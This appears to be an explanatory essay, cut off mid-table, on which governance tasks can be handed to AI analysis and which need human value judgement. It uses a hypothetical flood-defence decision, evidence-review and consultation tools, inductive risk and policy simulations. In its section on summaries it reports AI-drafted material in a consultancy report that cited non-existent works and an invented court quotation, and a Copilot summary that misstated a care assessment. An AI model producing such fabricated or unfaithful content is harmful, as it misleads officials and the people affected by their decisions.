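# Which governance tasks can be delegated to AI analysis and which must remain human judgement

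## How a public decision divides into analysis and judgement

Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) both to prepare public decisions and to carry them out. Programs summarise research and public comments, simulate the effects of proposed policies, search statutes for contradictions and draft arguments for ministers. Supporters of this usually add the condition that AI may do the analysis, but humans must choose among competing goods and answer for the result. Analysis here means working out what is true, what would follow from an option, or what reasons support it. Judgement means deciding what matters, how much it matters, and what to do about it.

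Versions of the proposal differ slightly. In *Sense making and making sense*, Sally Washington gives AI a part in every phase of policy work, curating evidence and testing options, and holds people accountable for the advice whether or not AI helped produce it. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) describes an oversight unit in Brazil's Federal District that reserves more of the work for its staff. The unit uses AI to process information and do the first structuring of documents, while people handle critical and technical analysis, adjudication and the decision itself.

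The reasons for keeping judgement with people also differ. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues on grounds of accountability that decisions which exercise governing authority need an answerable human being, however good the software's output is. It treats as unresolved whether software can exercise practical judgement. Better AI would not weaken this argument, but it would weaken the argument that people should keep judgement because AI does it badly.

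US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, 445 of them "high-impact", according to the inventory cited in Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). Broadly, a use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the high-impact uses (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*). The common techniques are text identification, summarising, pattern recognition, prediction and chatbots. GovExec (2026) found them in both high-impact and low-impact programmes, so knowing that an agency uses AI to summarise documents reveals little about the stakes.

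The totals are rough. Global Government Forum puts the previous year's count at 1,757, which means the total doubled in 2025, while CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) puts it at 2,133, for growth of about 70%. Only about half of the uses, 1,818, had reached a pilot or deployment. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether the rise came from better reporting or new uses, she said, "It's probably both and also NASA." The count also excludes some everyday use, because the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use certain off-the-shelf commercial products without listing each instance, though they must still list every high-impact use.

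### The steps of a decision

A hypothetical town must decide what to do about a river that floods. The decision has at least seven steps, and value choices can enter well before the vote.

| Step | In the invented town | Where a value choice can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Treating the problem as flood deaths, and not as insurance bills or the health of the river | Which harms count, to whom, over how many years |
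| Gathering evidence | Flood records, housing surveys, residents' submissions | How much evidence is enough |
| Predicting effects | Estimating deaths and displacement under each plan | What to measure, and how wide a margin of error to report |
| Checking consistency | Comparing each plan with planning law, the budget and earlier promises | Which conflicts the town can live with |
| Arguing the options | Making the best case for and against each plan | Whose objections get a full hearing |
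| Choosing | The council's vote | How much each good weighs against the others |
| Answering for the result | Facing residents, courts and voters afterwards | Who bears the consequences of a mistake |

AI tools already exist for several of these steps. Washington's examples include Parlex, a British tool that analyses years of parliamentary debate for clues to how politicians might react to a proposal, and a Canadian platform that calculates the burden of regulations from their text.

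Officials seldom work down such a table in order. Herbert Simon, the American theorist of organisations, divided decision-making into four phases: intelligence (finding and defining the problem), design (devising options), choice, and implementation. But according to the summary in *ABI Approach* (2024), he also held that each phase is itself a complex decision process, that phases run in parallel, and that people return to earlier ones. So people also make choices in the other phases, as the town does when it defines its problem as deaths.

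Sometimes officials skip steps. Laura Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls watching four men in a Downing Street room settle a policy overnight for announcement in the morning. Her main case is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of 2014 in which the British Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk probation cases to 21 private companies and tied their pay to results. Data on reoffending takes two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute it to a particular company. The ministry forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit but ran no pilot. A slightly smaller proportion of offenders reoffended after the reform, but those who did committed 22% more new crimes on average. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

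Hardly anyone disputed the aim of that reform. It failed because of a factual error: the ministry assumed it could measure what it was paying for. Gilbert suggests that better questioning would have exposed this sort of error, which is plausible, but by her own account probation staff did object and the ministry went ahead. An AI system that raised the same objection would have given the ministry analysis it already had.

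### Factual and value premises

Simon gave the classic account of the division between analysis and judgement in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He argued that a decision rests on factual premises and value premises. A factual premise is a claim about how things are or what an action would cause, such as the claim that a wall would avert eight deaths, and evidence can in principle show it to be false. A value premise is a claim about what is worth pursuing, such as the claim that the town should accept the loss of some homes to avert a death, and evidence alone cannot settle it. Rayner (1964), in *Fact and Value in University Decision‐Making*, drew the practical conclusion that a policy-making body needs ready access to advice and information, because deciding means comparing alternative means by their likely consequences.

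Arguments often hide a factual premise inside a value judgement, or the reverse. Gilbert describes a directive of April 2022 in which the same ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Government sources defended it by saying that softer words had damaged public confidence in the justice system. That defence depends on a factual claim about public opinion, although it sounds like a statement of priorities, and Gilbert could find no polling on the question. Analysis is useful here because it separates the factual claim from the priority. A minister who learns that no evidence connects the word "prisoners" with public confidence may still prefer it, but will then have to defend it as a preference.

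Simon conceded that his chain of means and ends does not cleanly separate facts from values, for two kinds of reason. The first is that people usually want an end for the sake of some further end, so a goal at one level is a means at the next level up. The town wants to avoid displacing households partly because of consequences that an analyst can estimate, such as children changing schools, elderly people losing the neighbours who look after them, and shops closing. Each further "why" adds to the factual part of the decision, but value judgements remain about more general goods such as health and companionship. The second is that people also care about the means themselves. For a family whose house has to go, relocation is a loss whatever it does for public safety.

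### Probability times worth

Decision theory states the same division as a formula. The value of an option is the sum, over everything that might happen, of how likely each outcome is multiplied by how good it would be:

V(a) = Σ p(o | a) × w(o)

Here *a* is an option and *o* is an outcome. The town uses analysis to estimate p(o | a), the probability of outcome *o* if it picks option *a*, and judgement to set w(o), the outcome's worth.

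Calculation can correct an estimate of probability, but it cannot in the same way correct a judgement of worth, such as the value a council places on a home. *Decision-Making Theory and Research*, an encyclopaedia entry, describes a test by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A witness who is right 80% of the time reports that a cab was blue, in a city where few cabs are blue. People often put the chance that the cab really was blue at 80%. Bayes's theorem, which also takes account of how rare blue cabs are, gives 41%. Other psychologists have disputed whether the popular answer is irrational, but their dispute is about the right way to calculate the probability.

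Suppose that the invented town has three plans, all equally costly, and that its analysts make these estimates:

| Plan | Deaths averted | Households displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 8 | 0 |
| Retreat (moving homes off the flood plain) | 12 | 200 |
| Partial wall | 7 | 50 |

Once someone has decided to compare the plans only on deaths averted and households displaced, analysis alone can rule out the partial wall. The full wall does better on both, so nobody who cares only about these two outcomes, in whatever proportion, has a reason to prefer the partial one. If residents also care about access to the river, and the partial wall preserves it, that plan becomes an option again.

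Analysis alone cannot settle the choice between the wall and retreat. Let *k* be the number of household displacements that the town would accept to avert one death. Measured in displacements, the wall is worth 8k and retreat is worth 12k − 200, so retreat is better if *k* is greater than 50. Fifty displacements per death is the switching rate, the exchange rate between two goods at which the better option changes. The analysts can calculate this rate exactly, but their flood model cannot determine whether averting one death outweighs 50 displacements.

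Suppose the analysts are unsure of the four-death gap between the plans, and it could be anything from 2 to 8. The switching rate is 200 divided by the gap, so it runs from 100 down to 25. A councillor whose own rate is 15 should vote for the wall anywhere in that range, and one whose rate is 150 should vote for retreat, so better forecasts would not change either vote. For a councillor at 60, retreat is right only if the gap is larger than about 3.3 deaths, so she has good reason to ask for more analysis. The value of the analysis therefore depends on the councillors' judgement. Setting the range also requires judgement, because how sure the analysts must be before they rule out a gap of 1 or of 10 depends on which error would do more harm. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk.

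The arithmetic also contains value choices. With a constant *k*, the two-hundredth displaced household counts exactly as much as the first, although emptying a whole street may do harm that moving one family does not. The general formula does not require this, because w(o) is the worth of a whole outcome and can fall faster as displacements increase. But it does average over possible futures. If the gap is 2 with probability two-thirds and 8 with probability one-third, the average is 4 and, with a constant *k*, the switching rate is again 50. A council that wanted to judge each plan only by its worst case would need a different rule.

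The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb built a model of AI on the same split. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is fixed, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Prediction gives information about the state. They define judgement as the effort of working out the payoff of each action in each state. Cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable, provided that judgement is not too difficult. If somebody has already worked out the payoffs for every relevant state, a machine can take the whole decision, so human judgement can come long before the decision itself. The model fits a firm better than a town, though, because it assumes a single decision-maker who has payoffs to discover. The councillors at 15, 60 and 150 disagree, and further reflection may not bring them to agree.

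Psychologists have a more basic objection. A standard way to help people make a risky choice is to have them assess the likelihood and the worth of each outcome separately, then combine the two. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reviewed evidence from several areas of psychology and concluded that the assumption behind this separation is too simple. People's estimates of likelihood shift systematically with what is at stake, particularly with whether overestimating or underestimating would cost them more. An engineer who expects far more blame for a flood that nobody predicted than for a false alarm may overstate the risk. If the council then also weighs deaths heavily, the same fear is counted twice. The finding concerns human estimators, and the formula can still serve as a standard for how to decide. But any comparison with machines should allow for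 the fact that people's analysis is less separate from their judgement than the formula suggests.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system do a task and using its output without redoing the work. A councillor who reads an AI summary of 4,000 submissions has delegated the reading, even if she decides everything else herself.

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised a ten-level scale of how much of a decision a computer handles. At the lowest level the computer gives no help. At higher levels it lists the options, narrows them down, or suggests one. Above those levels, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, or unless a person vetoes it within a set time. Near the top it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the top it acts without any human involvement. For public decisions the main levels are informing, recommending, deciding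 subject to approval or veto, and deciding outright. Laws in some places bar the highest levels for certain decisions.

The flood example shows that value premises enter quite low on this scale. A program that lists the three plans with their effects needs no value for *k*. If it rules out the partial wall, it relies on the choice of columns. If it recommends retreat, it has in effect used a *k* above 50, whether or not anyone entered one. A recommendation meant only to advise the council would therefore already contain the trade-off that the common proposal reserves for the council.

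Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with four, one for each stage of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had already separated stages in a similar way. Its panel recommended reliable, high-level automation for acquiring, integrating and presenting information, and decision aids for controllers, such as tools for resolving conflicts between aircraft. For carrying out a chosen action, the panel defined only two levels, manual and automated.

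Most of the town's steps fit these stages. Gathering evidence is acquisition, predicting effects and checking consistency are analysis, and the vote is selection. Arguing the options does not fit neatly into either analysis or selection. Framing the question and answering for the result have no stage, understandably, since the scheme is for control rooms, where the goal of keeping aircraft apart is given and the chain of command already exists. A town has to supply both. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar omission in current AI applications, which commonly run from data to prediction to action. It proposes treating context, authority and accountability as parts of the decision process.

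Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation at every level changes human activity and does not merely replace it. A councillor who reads only the summary may catch fewer of the summary's errors than one who has read the submissions. She may also accept it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

### Three kinds of administrative action

Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, sorts government decisions by how much discretion and value judgement they involve, and proposes a different role for AI in each category.

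Routine adjudication applies fairly definite criteria to many cases, for example to decide whether an applicant's condition meets the statutory definition of disability. Caputo would let AI process applications, flag unusual cases and write individual explanations in place of form letters. He first describes AI as an aid to human adjudicators, then suggests centralising adjudication in one or a few systems. A successful appeal against one biased official corrects a single case, whereas correcting a shared system improves every case it handles. But a flaw in a shared system also affects every applicant until somebody finds it. Caputo acknowledges this risk and makes auditing central to his proposal.

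Technical rulemaking turns science, economics and policy into general standards. Caputo's example is a revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, drew 700,000 comments and required a 200-page preamble. He would use AI to summarise evidence, translate technical findings into ordinary language and group comments by issue. He writes that AI cannot remove scientific uncertainty, and that the aim is to make expert judgement easier to audit, not to replace it.

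Value-laden trade-offs are questions such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, or how to balance privacy against security in surveillance. Caputo argues that AI should set out these trade-offs and identify who gains and who loses, but leave the choice to democratic institutions. An AI system that claimed to resolve them would risk values laundering, which means presenting a contested choice as a neutral technical result.

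Caputo's proposal is a design that he does not claim to have tested. His categories also overlap. He includes deciding how much cost is justified for a given reduction in risk among the tasks of technical rulemaking, but this amounts to setting a switching rate. An agency could hand AI most of the work on the air-quality record and still face a question of the same form as the town's choice between the wall and retreat. Routine adjudication also depends on value premises, which legislators settled earlier in the statute. If the invented town chooses retreat, officials will have to decide which households qualify for relocation money. AI could check addresses against a flood map at very little cost, but the council must first decide whether tenants should receive as much as owners.

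## Gathering and sorting evidence

Before the town's councillors can compare a wall with retreat, someone has to find out how such schemes have worked elsewhere and what 4,000 residents have written about them. This work usually has five steps, and language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do at least part of each.

| Step | What the system does | What people must set | How errors arise |
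|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Turns a question into database queries and collects the results | The question, the databases, the dates and languages | A missing synonym hides a whole group of studies |
| Screening | Scores each document or marks it as relevant or irrelevant | The criteria and the cut-off | A relevant study falls below the cut-off |
| Extraction | Copies figures and findings into a table | Which facts to record, and how to grade their quality | The table shows a wrong figure, or the right figure for the wrong group |
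| Grouping | Labels passages and gathers the labels into themes | The number of themes and the rules for merging them | A rare concern vanishes into a common one |
| Summary | Writes a short account of the whole | The length, the reader, what the account must include | A sentence or reference has no source behind it |

Losses compound from step to step. If each of five steps preserves 95% of the important evidence and the losses are unrelated, about 77% reaches the briefing. Later steps rarely recover what earlier ones lost. If the search misses a study, for example, nobody can summarise it.

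### Searching and screening

Medicine has the strictest version of this work, the systematic review, in which researchers try to find every study relevant to a question and combine the results under rules written in advance. Many reviews take more than a year. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) compared graduate-level researchers with otto-SR, a program that uses language models for most of the work. In a screening test that drew on 32,357 citations from five finished reviews, otto-SR missed 3.3% of the studies that belonged in the reviews, while the human researchers missed 18.3%. Both wrongly kept about 2% of the rest.

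The team then had otto-SR redo 12 reviews by Cochrane, a publisher of health reviews. This took two days, and Cao estimated that the same work would take people about 12 work-years. The program found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the difference may come from updating the reviews. After two people checked the discrepancies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Published reviews evidently miss studies too, so a test that treats them as the right answer will count some of the software's correct finds as mistakes.

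An independent test of other tools had worse results. *AI-Assisted Systematic Review* (Sung, Altahsh and Garrison, 2026) repeated the searches behind 25 recent Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 rank the resulting 144,120 abstracts by how likely each was to belong in its review. A researcher who read only the top 15% would have missed 110 of the 535 main publications (about 21%). Finding all of them would have required reading 89% of the abstracts. The study also tested ASReviewLab, a specialised tool that learns from a reviewer's decisions as they work, on ten of the reviews. After 500 abstracts per review, 11% of the included studies were still missing.

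These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. otto-SR judged citations against each review's criteria, whereas GPT-5 ranked thousands of abstracts and the researchers then applied a cut-off. According to UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, otto-SR screened citations with GPT-4.1, an older model than GPT-5, so the set-up of the task probably mattered more than the model. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt might have helped. However, otto-SR's developers tested it themselves, which is a reason to wait for an independent replication.

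Specialists remain cautious about using AI to review evidence. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a shared test from 422 published meta-analyses, mixing eligible studies with plausible but ineligible ones, and found that existing AI systems fall short. Cochrane's editor-in-chief writes in *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* that current tools are "far from ready for mainstream adoption". But Cochrane aims to find every relevant study. A council that wants to know roughly how relocated families fare may reasonably accept a search that misses a fifth of the studies, provided the missing ones do not favour one conclusion.

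A thorough search also brings in fraudulent papers. Reynolds, in *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, worries about people using AI to generate fake studies. A fake that reports the right kind of trial on the right kind of patient would meet the eligibility criteria, so better screening for relevance would not catch it.

### Extracting and grading

To test data extraction, otto-SR's developers checked 4,495 data points from 495 studies. The program got 6.9% of them wrong and the human researchers got 20.3% wrong. At those rates, a table of 50 figures on past relocation schemes would contain three or four errors if software compiled it and about ten if people did. An error in a scheme's start date may not affect the advice, but an error in the number of households that later moved back could.

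Someone also has to decide how far to trust each study. otto-SR's ratings of bias agreed closely with the reference ratings for randomised trials (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74). Medicine has standard checklists for this, but government evidence is more varied. In the first version of Policy Atlas, a research tool from the British innovation charity Nesta, a language model gave each document a single score for strength of evidence. Users could not tell how the model had arrived at the score, so they could not challenge it. Nesta then separated the type of evidence from the numerical score. The town would need to do the same, because an engineering model of the river and interviews with relocated families are useful for different things, and scoring both on one scale would hide a decision about which matters more.

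### Grouping

In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle (2026) compared four ways of grouping the material in 63 United Nations documents on AI from 2017 to 2024. The task was thematic analysis, in which an analyst labels meaningful passages with short codes and then groups the codes into themes.

Five experts analysed the texts by hand, and their analysis was the deepest. They noticed relationships and assumptions that the texts left unstated, while the AI models missed important context. At the other extreme, a statistical topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur together, produced 14 rough topics at very little cost. It supplied no quotations to support them, and Turobov and Coyle recommend it only for an overview.

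In the assisted workflow, the researchers used a customised version of GPT-4 in a chat window, following a written protocol they had first set out in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024). The model returned 713 distinct codes, each with a quotation, and the researchers built 12 themes from them. Turobov and Coyle judge that this workflow gave the best balance of depth and scope. People still had to validate the output throughout, because the model followed instructions inconsistently, sometimes produced spurious results and could not process very long documents.

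The last workflow was a script that sent each document to the model with fixed instructions. It generated 473 codes and 57 themes, many of them overlapping because the script analysed each document separately. The researchers cut the 57 themes to nine in two further passes, one to merge themes and one to resolve the remaining overlaps. They wrote the criteria for both passes and checked the final themes against the codes and quotations.

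Turobov and Coyle point out that whoever writes such criteria decides which themes exist. Suppose that each of the town's 4,000 submissions makes one main point. Seven hundred residents want to keep their access to the river, 600 say that the compensation for relocated households is too low, and 500 fear losing the neighbours who look after them. The rest raise smaller concerns. If the analysts merge all points about the same policy, compensation and neighbours become "objections to relocation", which tops the list with 1,100 submissions. If they merge only points that have the same remedy, the two stay separate, because larger payments would not replace lost neighbours, and river access comes first. Both lists are accurate and rest on genuine quotations, but under the first rule the briefing does not mention the fear of losing neighbours.

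Human coders also produce overlapping themes. In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), researchers coding by hand found 59 themes in the European Union's AI Act and 52 in an earlier set of EU ethics guidelines, with several in common. Other studies fix the number or list of topics in advance. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) set its software to find exactly ten topics in every policy area, partly because its scoring form allowed at most ten items. At one stage of *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a language model coded 49 policy documents using only the codes in a codebook the researchers supplied, so no subject missing from the codebook could appear in those results.

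Turobov and Coyle studied one small collection with a 2024 model, and since their experts served as the standard, the comparison could not reveal the experts' mistakes. A newer model might read all 63 documents together and return nine themes without help, but it would still merge some ideas and separate others by a rule that nobody had written down. This supports their advice that every analysis done with a model should have its own explicit protocol, and that an accountable official should approve the workflow.

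### Consult

Consult, the British government's tool for public consultations, divides the work of grouping answers between software and staff. According to *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government unit that built the tool, software groups the answers to each question and proposes a list of themes. The policy team adds, edits or removes themes and signs off the list. A language model then assigns one or more of the approved themes to every answer.

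In 2025 the Independent Water Commission used Consult in its review of the water industry in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Reviewers in a later test took a median of 19 seconds per answer, and at that pace 22 hours covers about 4,200 answers. If 22 hours was the experts' combined working time, they cannot have checked everything, and the staff had delegated most of the sorting to the tool.

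The headline figure also combines very different material. The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, of which about 48,300 came through campaigns by environmental and activist groups and only 1,605 through the official online form. Many water companies, regulators and charities sent long submissions in their own format, which policy experts read individually. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it means that organisations' submissions got a person's full attention, while most responses from the public were only labelled.

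People had shaped the results even earlier, when they wrote the questions. One question asked respondents to pick the most important outcome from a list, and "other" came second with 17%. When the Commission analysed the free-text answers of 361 of these people, the most common theme was nationalisation, which the list had not offered.

How well does Consult agree with human coders? The government reports that it matched one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other 55% of the time. The comparison flatters the tool, which had two chances to find a match where each group had one. The F1 score is fairer. It combines the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found with the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepts:

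F1 = 2 × (found × accepted) / (found + accepted)

If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to an answer and Consult assigns only A, Consult has found half of the reviewer's themes and added no others, which gives an F1 of 0.67. On the water review, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. Consult's lead is much smaller on this measure. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) found an F1 of 0.76 and a nearly identical ranking of themes on an earlier Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures.

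The fullest test used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. Consult's labels scored 0.816 against those of a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. Ranking the themes by the reviewers' labels instead of Consult's moved them by half a place on average. Consult did equally well on answers from disabled and non-disabled people.

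The reviewers, however, saw Consult's labels and changed those they disagreed with. When two people make unrelated changes to the same starting labels, each ends up closer to the starting labels than to the other person, so the gap between 0.816 and 0.710 is weak evidence that Consult is better than a human coder. The gap does suggest that the labels contained few obvious errors, because two reviewers who corrected the same mistake would have agreed with each other. The evaluators would have to hide Consult's labels to learn whether people would choose the same ones on their own.

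Another result gives reason to be wary of any single score. For answers that came through a campaign website, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers, who scored only 0.48 against each other. In the next round, with the same kind of material but one reviewer per answer, it scored 0.86. The score must therefore depend heavily on how people do the reviewing.

The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity concerned with poverty, raises another objection. It argues that counting themes works against the "golden nugget", the one story that changes an official's mind, and that officials lose something when they stop reading what people wrote in their own words. By contrast, DSIT's *Consult*, the official transparency record for the tool, states that analysts freed from sorting can study the responses in more depth. Either could happen, depending on whether managers let analysts spend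 the saved hours reading. The dashboard does let officials open the original responses.

### Summaries and references

An AI system can write a fluent summary that its sources do not support. Australia's employment department agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on the computerised system that penalises jobseekers, and published the report in 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that do not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had agreed to a partial refund. The corrected version disclosed the use of a language model, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

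That reassurance is uncomfortable because, if the recommendations stand without the references, the references never supported them, and a reader of the original could not have known which citations mattered. The problem is not limited to one consultancy. Covidence's *AI won’t replace methods skills, it depends on them*, a blog post by a company that sells review software, cites a 2026 audit in *The Lancet* that found a sharp rise in fabricated references in biomedical papers since 2023.

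Invented references are easy to catch because anyone can look them up, but a summary that misreports a real document is harder to detect. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services. One described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise a care assessment and found that it had "called out something completely different". The interviewee said the person might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read the summary critically. This is a single second-hand account and does not show how often such errors occur. But the social worker could recognise the mistake because she knew the case, whereas an official who delegates the reading of 4,000 strangers' submissions has no such knowledge to check against.

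Cochrane and three similar organisations hold the people who produce an evidence review ultimately responsible for it, including for the decision to use AI (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, 2025).

### Inductive risk and the flood warning

Screening tools need a cut-off, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about who should set one. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If he is right, this problem, known as inductive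 risk, makes value judgement part of the analyst's job.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to those who have to act. He added that nobody could sensibly accept a hypothesis for all purposes, since the same claim may guide many actions with different stakes.

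A flood warning shows what he had in mind. Let *p* be the probability of a flood tonight, F the cost of evacuating when no flood comes, and M the extra loss if a flood comes and people have stayed. Evacuating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and staying has an expected cost of p × M. Evacuation is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M)

At a campsite, where leaving is easy and a flood could kill, the harm from a false alarm might be rated 1 and the harm from a missed flood 19. The manager should then evacuate if the chance of a flood is above 1/20, or 5%. At a care home, where moving frail residents is itself dangerous, the harms might be rated 1 and 4, which puts the threshold at 20%. If forecasters put the chance of a flood at 10%, the campsite should evacuate and the care home should not, even though both managers believe the same forecast. A forecaster who announced only "flood" or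 "no flood" would have imposed a single threshold on both, so Jeffrey's advice is clearly good for a forecast like this.

Rudner had anticipated this move. He argued that a forecaster who reports 10% accepts that 10% is the right figure, and must decide when she has checked enough to accept it. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that she is only stating how confident she is. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas (2000) shifted the argument to the handling of evidence, where that answer is less convincing. Her main case was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to classify slides of rat liver, and experts who later re-examined the slides from one study counted different numbers of tumours. With a borderline slide, pathologists risk needless regulation if they call it cancerous and harm to people's health if they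 call it harmless. Any probability that a statistician calculates from the tumour counts depends on how the pathologists classified those slides.

An AI pipeline involves many such choices. Matching 4,000 submissions to 12 themes, for example, takes 48,000 yes-or-no labels. Jeffrey's advice can still work for some of them. Screening software can output the probability that a study is relevant, and a person can set the cut-off with the flood-warning formula. If missing a relevant study is 99 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, the team should read everything with more than a 1% chance of being relevant. Analysts could also count themes by adding up probabilities instead of labels. Both uses require trustworthy probabilities, meaning that about one in a hundred of the studies rated at 1% is relevant. GPT-5's ranking in the test by Sung and colleagues is not reassuring, because it placed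 at least one included study below most of the irrelevant ones.

Many tools output only a decision, with the threshold hidden in the wording of a prompt or in the model's training. In the Incubator for AI's test, reviewers added 19,047 theme labels to Consult's and removed 6,498, which means that Consult had a higher threshold for assigning themes than they did. Whether it was too high depends on whether the department would rather miss a complaint or record one that the respondent did not make. The F1 score cannot settle this, because it gives both errors equal weight, which is itself a choice about how much each error matters.

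Even if the probabilities are perfect, no councillor will read 48,000 of them, so an analyst must at some point write "many residents" or "little evidence". In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, Katie Steele (2012) argued that advisers who convert their beliefs into the coarser terms their audience uses have to consider which error would be worse. If a council defines "many" in advance, it narrows the analyst's discretion and makes that value judgement itself.

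Jeffrey's proposal does not help with grouping themes. There is no fact about whether low compensation and lost neighbours are one theme or two, so an analyst has no probability to report. She can instead group the submissions under several defensible rules and show the council whether the order of concerns changes. It does change in the invented tally, so if the briefing includes only one of the two lists, whoever chose the grouping rule has also decided which concern is presented as the residents' main one.

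## Simulating and forecasting what a policy would do

The comparison between a wall and retreat assumed that the town's analysts knew how many deaths each plan would avert and how many households it would displace. A model of the river can provide some of this information, but it can't predict how many families will accept an offer to move or whether the shops will survive after some families leave. To predict what people will do, the analysts can simulate them in three main ways or ask forecasters for a probability.

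| Method | What goes in | How it runs | What comes out | How analysts check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model | Programmed individuals, each with a rule of behaviour | Each one applies its rule repeatedly while the others change the situation | Totals over time, such as households gone after five years | Against past events or experiments with people |
| Policy search by reinforcement learning | A simulated economy, a goal for its members and a goal for the government | Software tries actions and repeats those that score well | A policy, such as a set of tax rates | Against simple cases that theory has already solved |
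| Simulated citizens | Descriptions of people, and a question | A language model answers in each person's place | A spread of answers | Against the answers of real people |

### Agent-based models

Suppose ten households live on one street, and each will accept the town's relocation offer once a certain number of neighbours have left. The first household needs no departures, the second needs one, the third two, and so on up to nine. In a simulation, the first departure triggers the second, and eventually all ten households leave. But if the second household waits for two departures instead of one, the first household leaves and nobody follows. This change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6, a difference that a survey would hardly detect. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this pattern in the 1970s.

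Agent-based models can reveal such chain reactions, which a study of average households would miss. Economists have used them to study risk in the housing market with millions of simulated individuals, and to design tax audits with simulated individuals whose behaviour they calibrated in real experiments. But *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) points out that simulated individuals often follow rigid rules. If the town doubled its payment, the ten households would still wait for the same number of neighbours unless the programmer had also written a rule about money.

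### The AI Economist

Zheng and colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce, replaced fixed rules with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Four or ten simulated workers moved around a grid, gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for coins. A worker's score rose with income after tax and fell with labour. A simulated planner set the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the workers received equal shares of the revenue. The planner's score was a measure of social welfare.

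The planner and the workers learned at the same time, which made training unstable because every tax change altered which choices were best for the workers. The team therefore let the workers practise under random taxes before the planner began to optimise. To check the method, they ran it in a much simpler economy where the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax, and the planner arrived at almost the same rates. No such formula exists for the grid economy. With four workers in that economy, the learned taxes beat Saez's formula by 8% on one measure of welfare and by 12% on another. The highest earners had learned to shift income between years to pay less tax, although nobody had programmed them to.

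The learned tax rates were highest for incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues write that they cannot give an intuitive explanation of such schedules, so a minister would find it awkward to defend one in parliament.

One of the two measures of welfare was equality multiplied by productivity. To see how much depends on that choice, take three workers and three tax schedules, and let equality be 1 minus the gap between the richest and the poorest as a share of total income. (For three people this is a rescaled form of the Gini coefficient, the most common measure of inequality.)

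| Schedule | Incomes after tax | Total | Equality | Equality × total | Poorest worker's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10, 30, 80 | 120 | 0.42 | 50 | 10 |
| Moderate tax | 20, 30, 50 | 100 | 0.70 | 70 | 20 |
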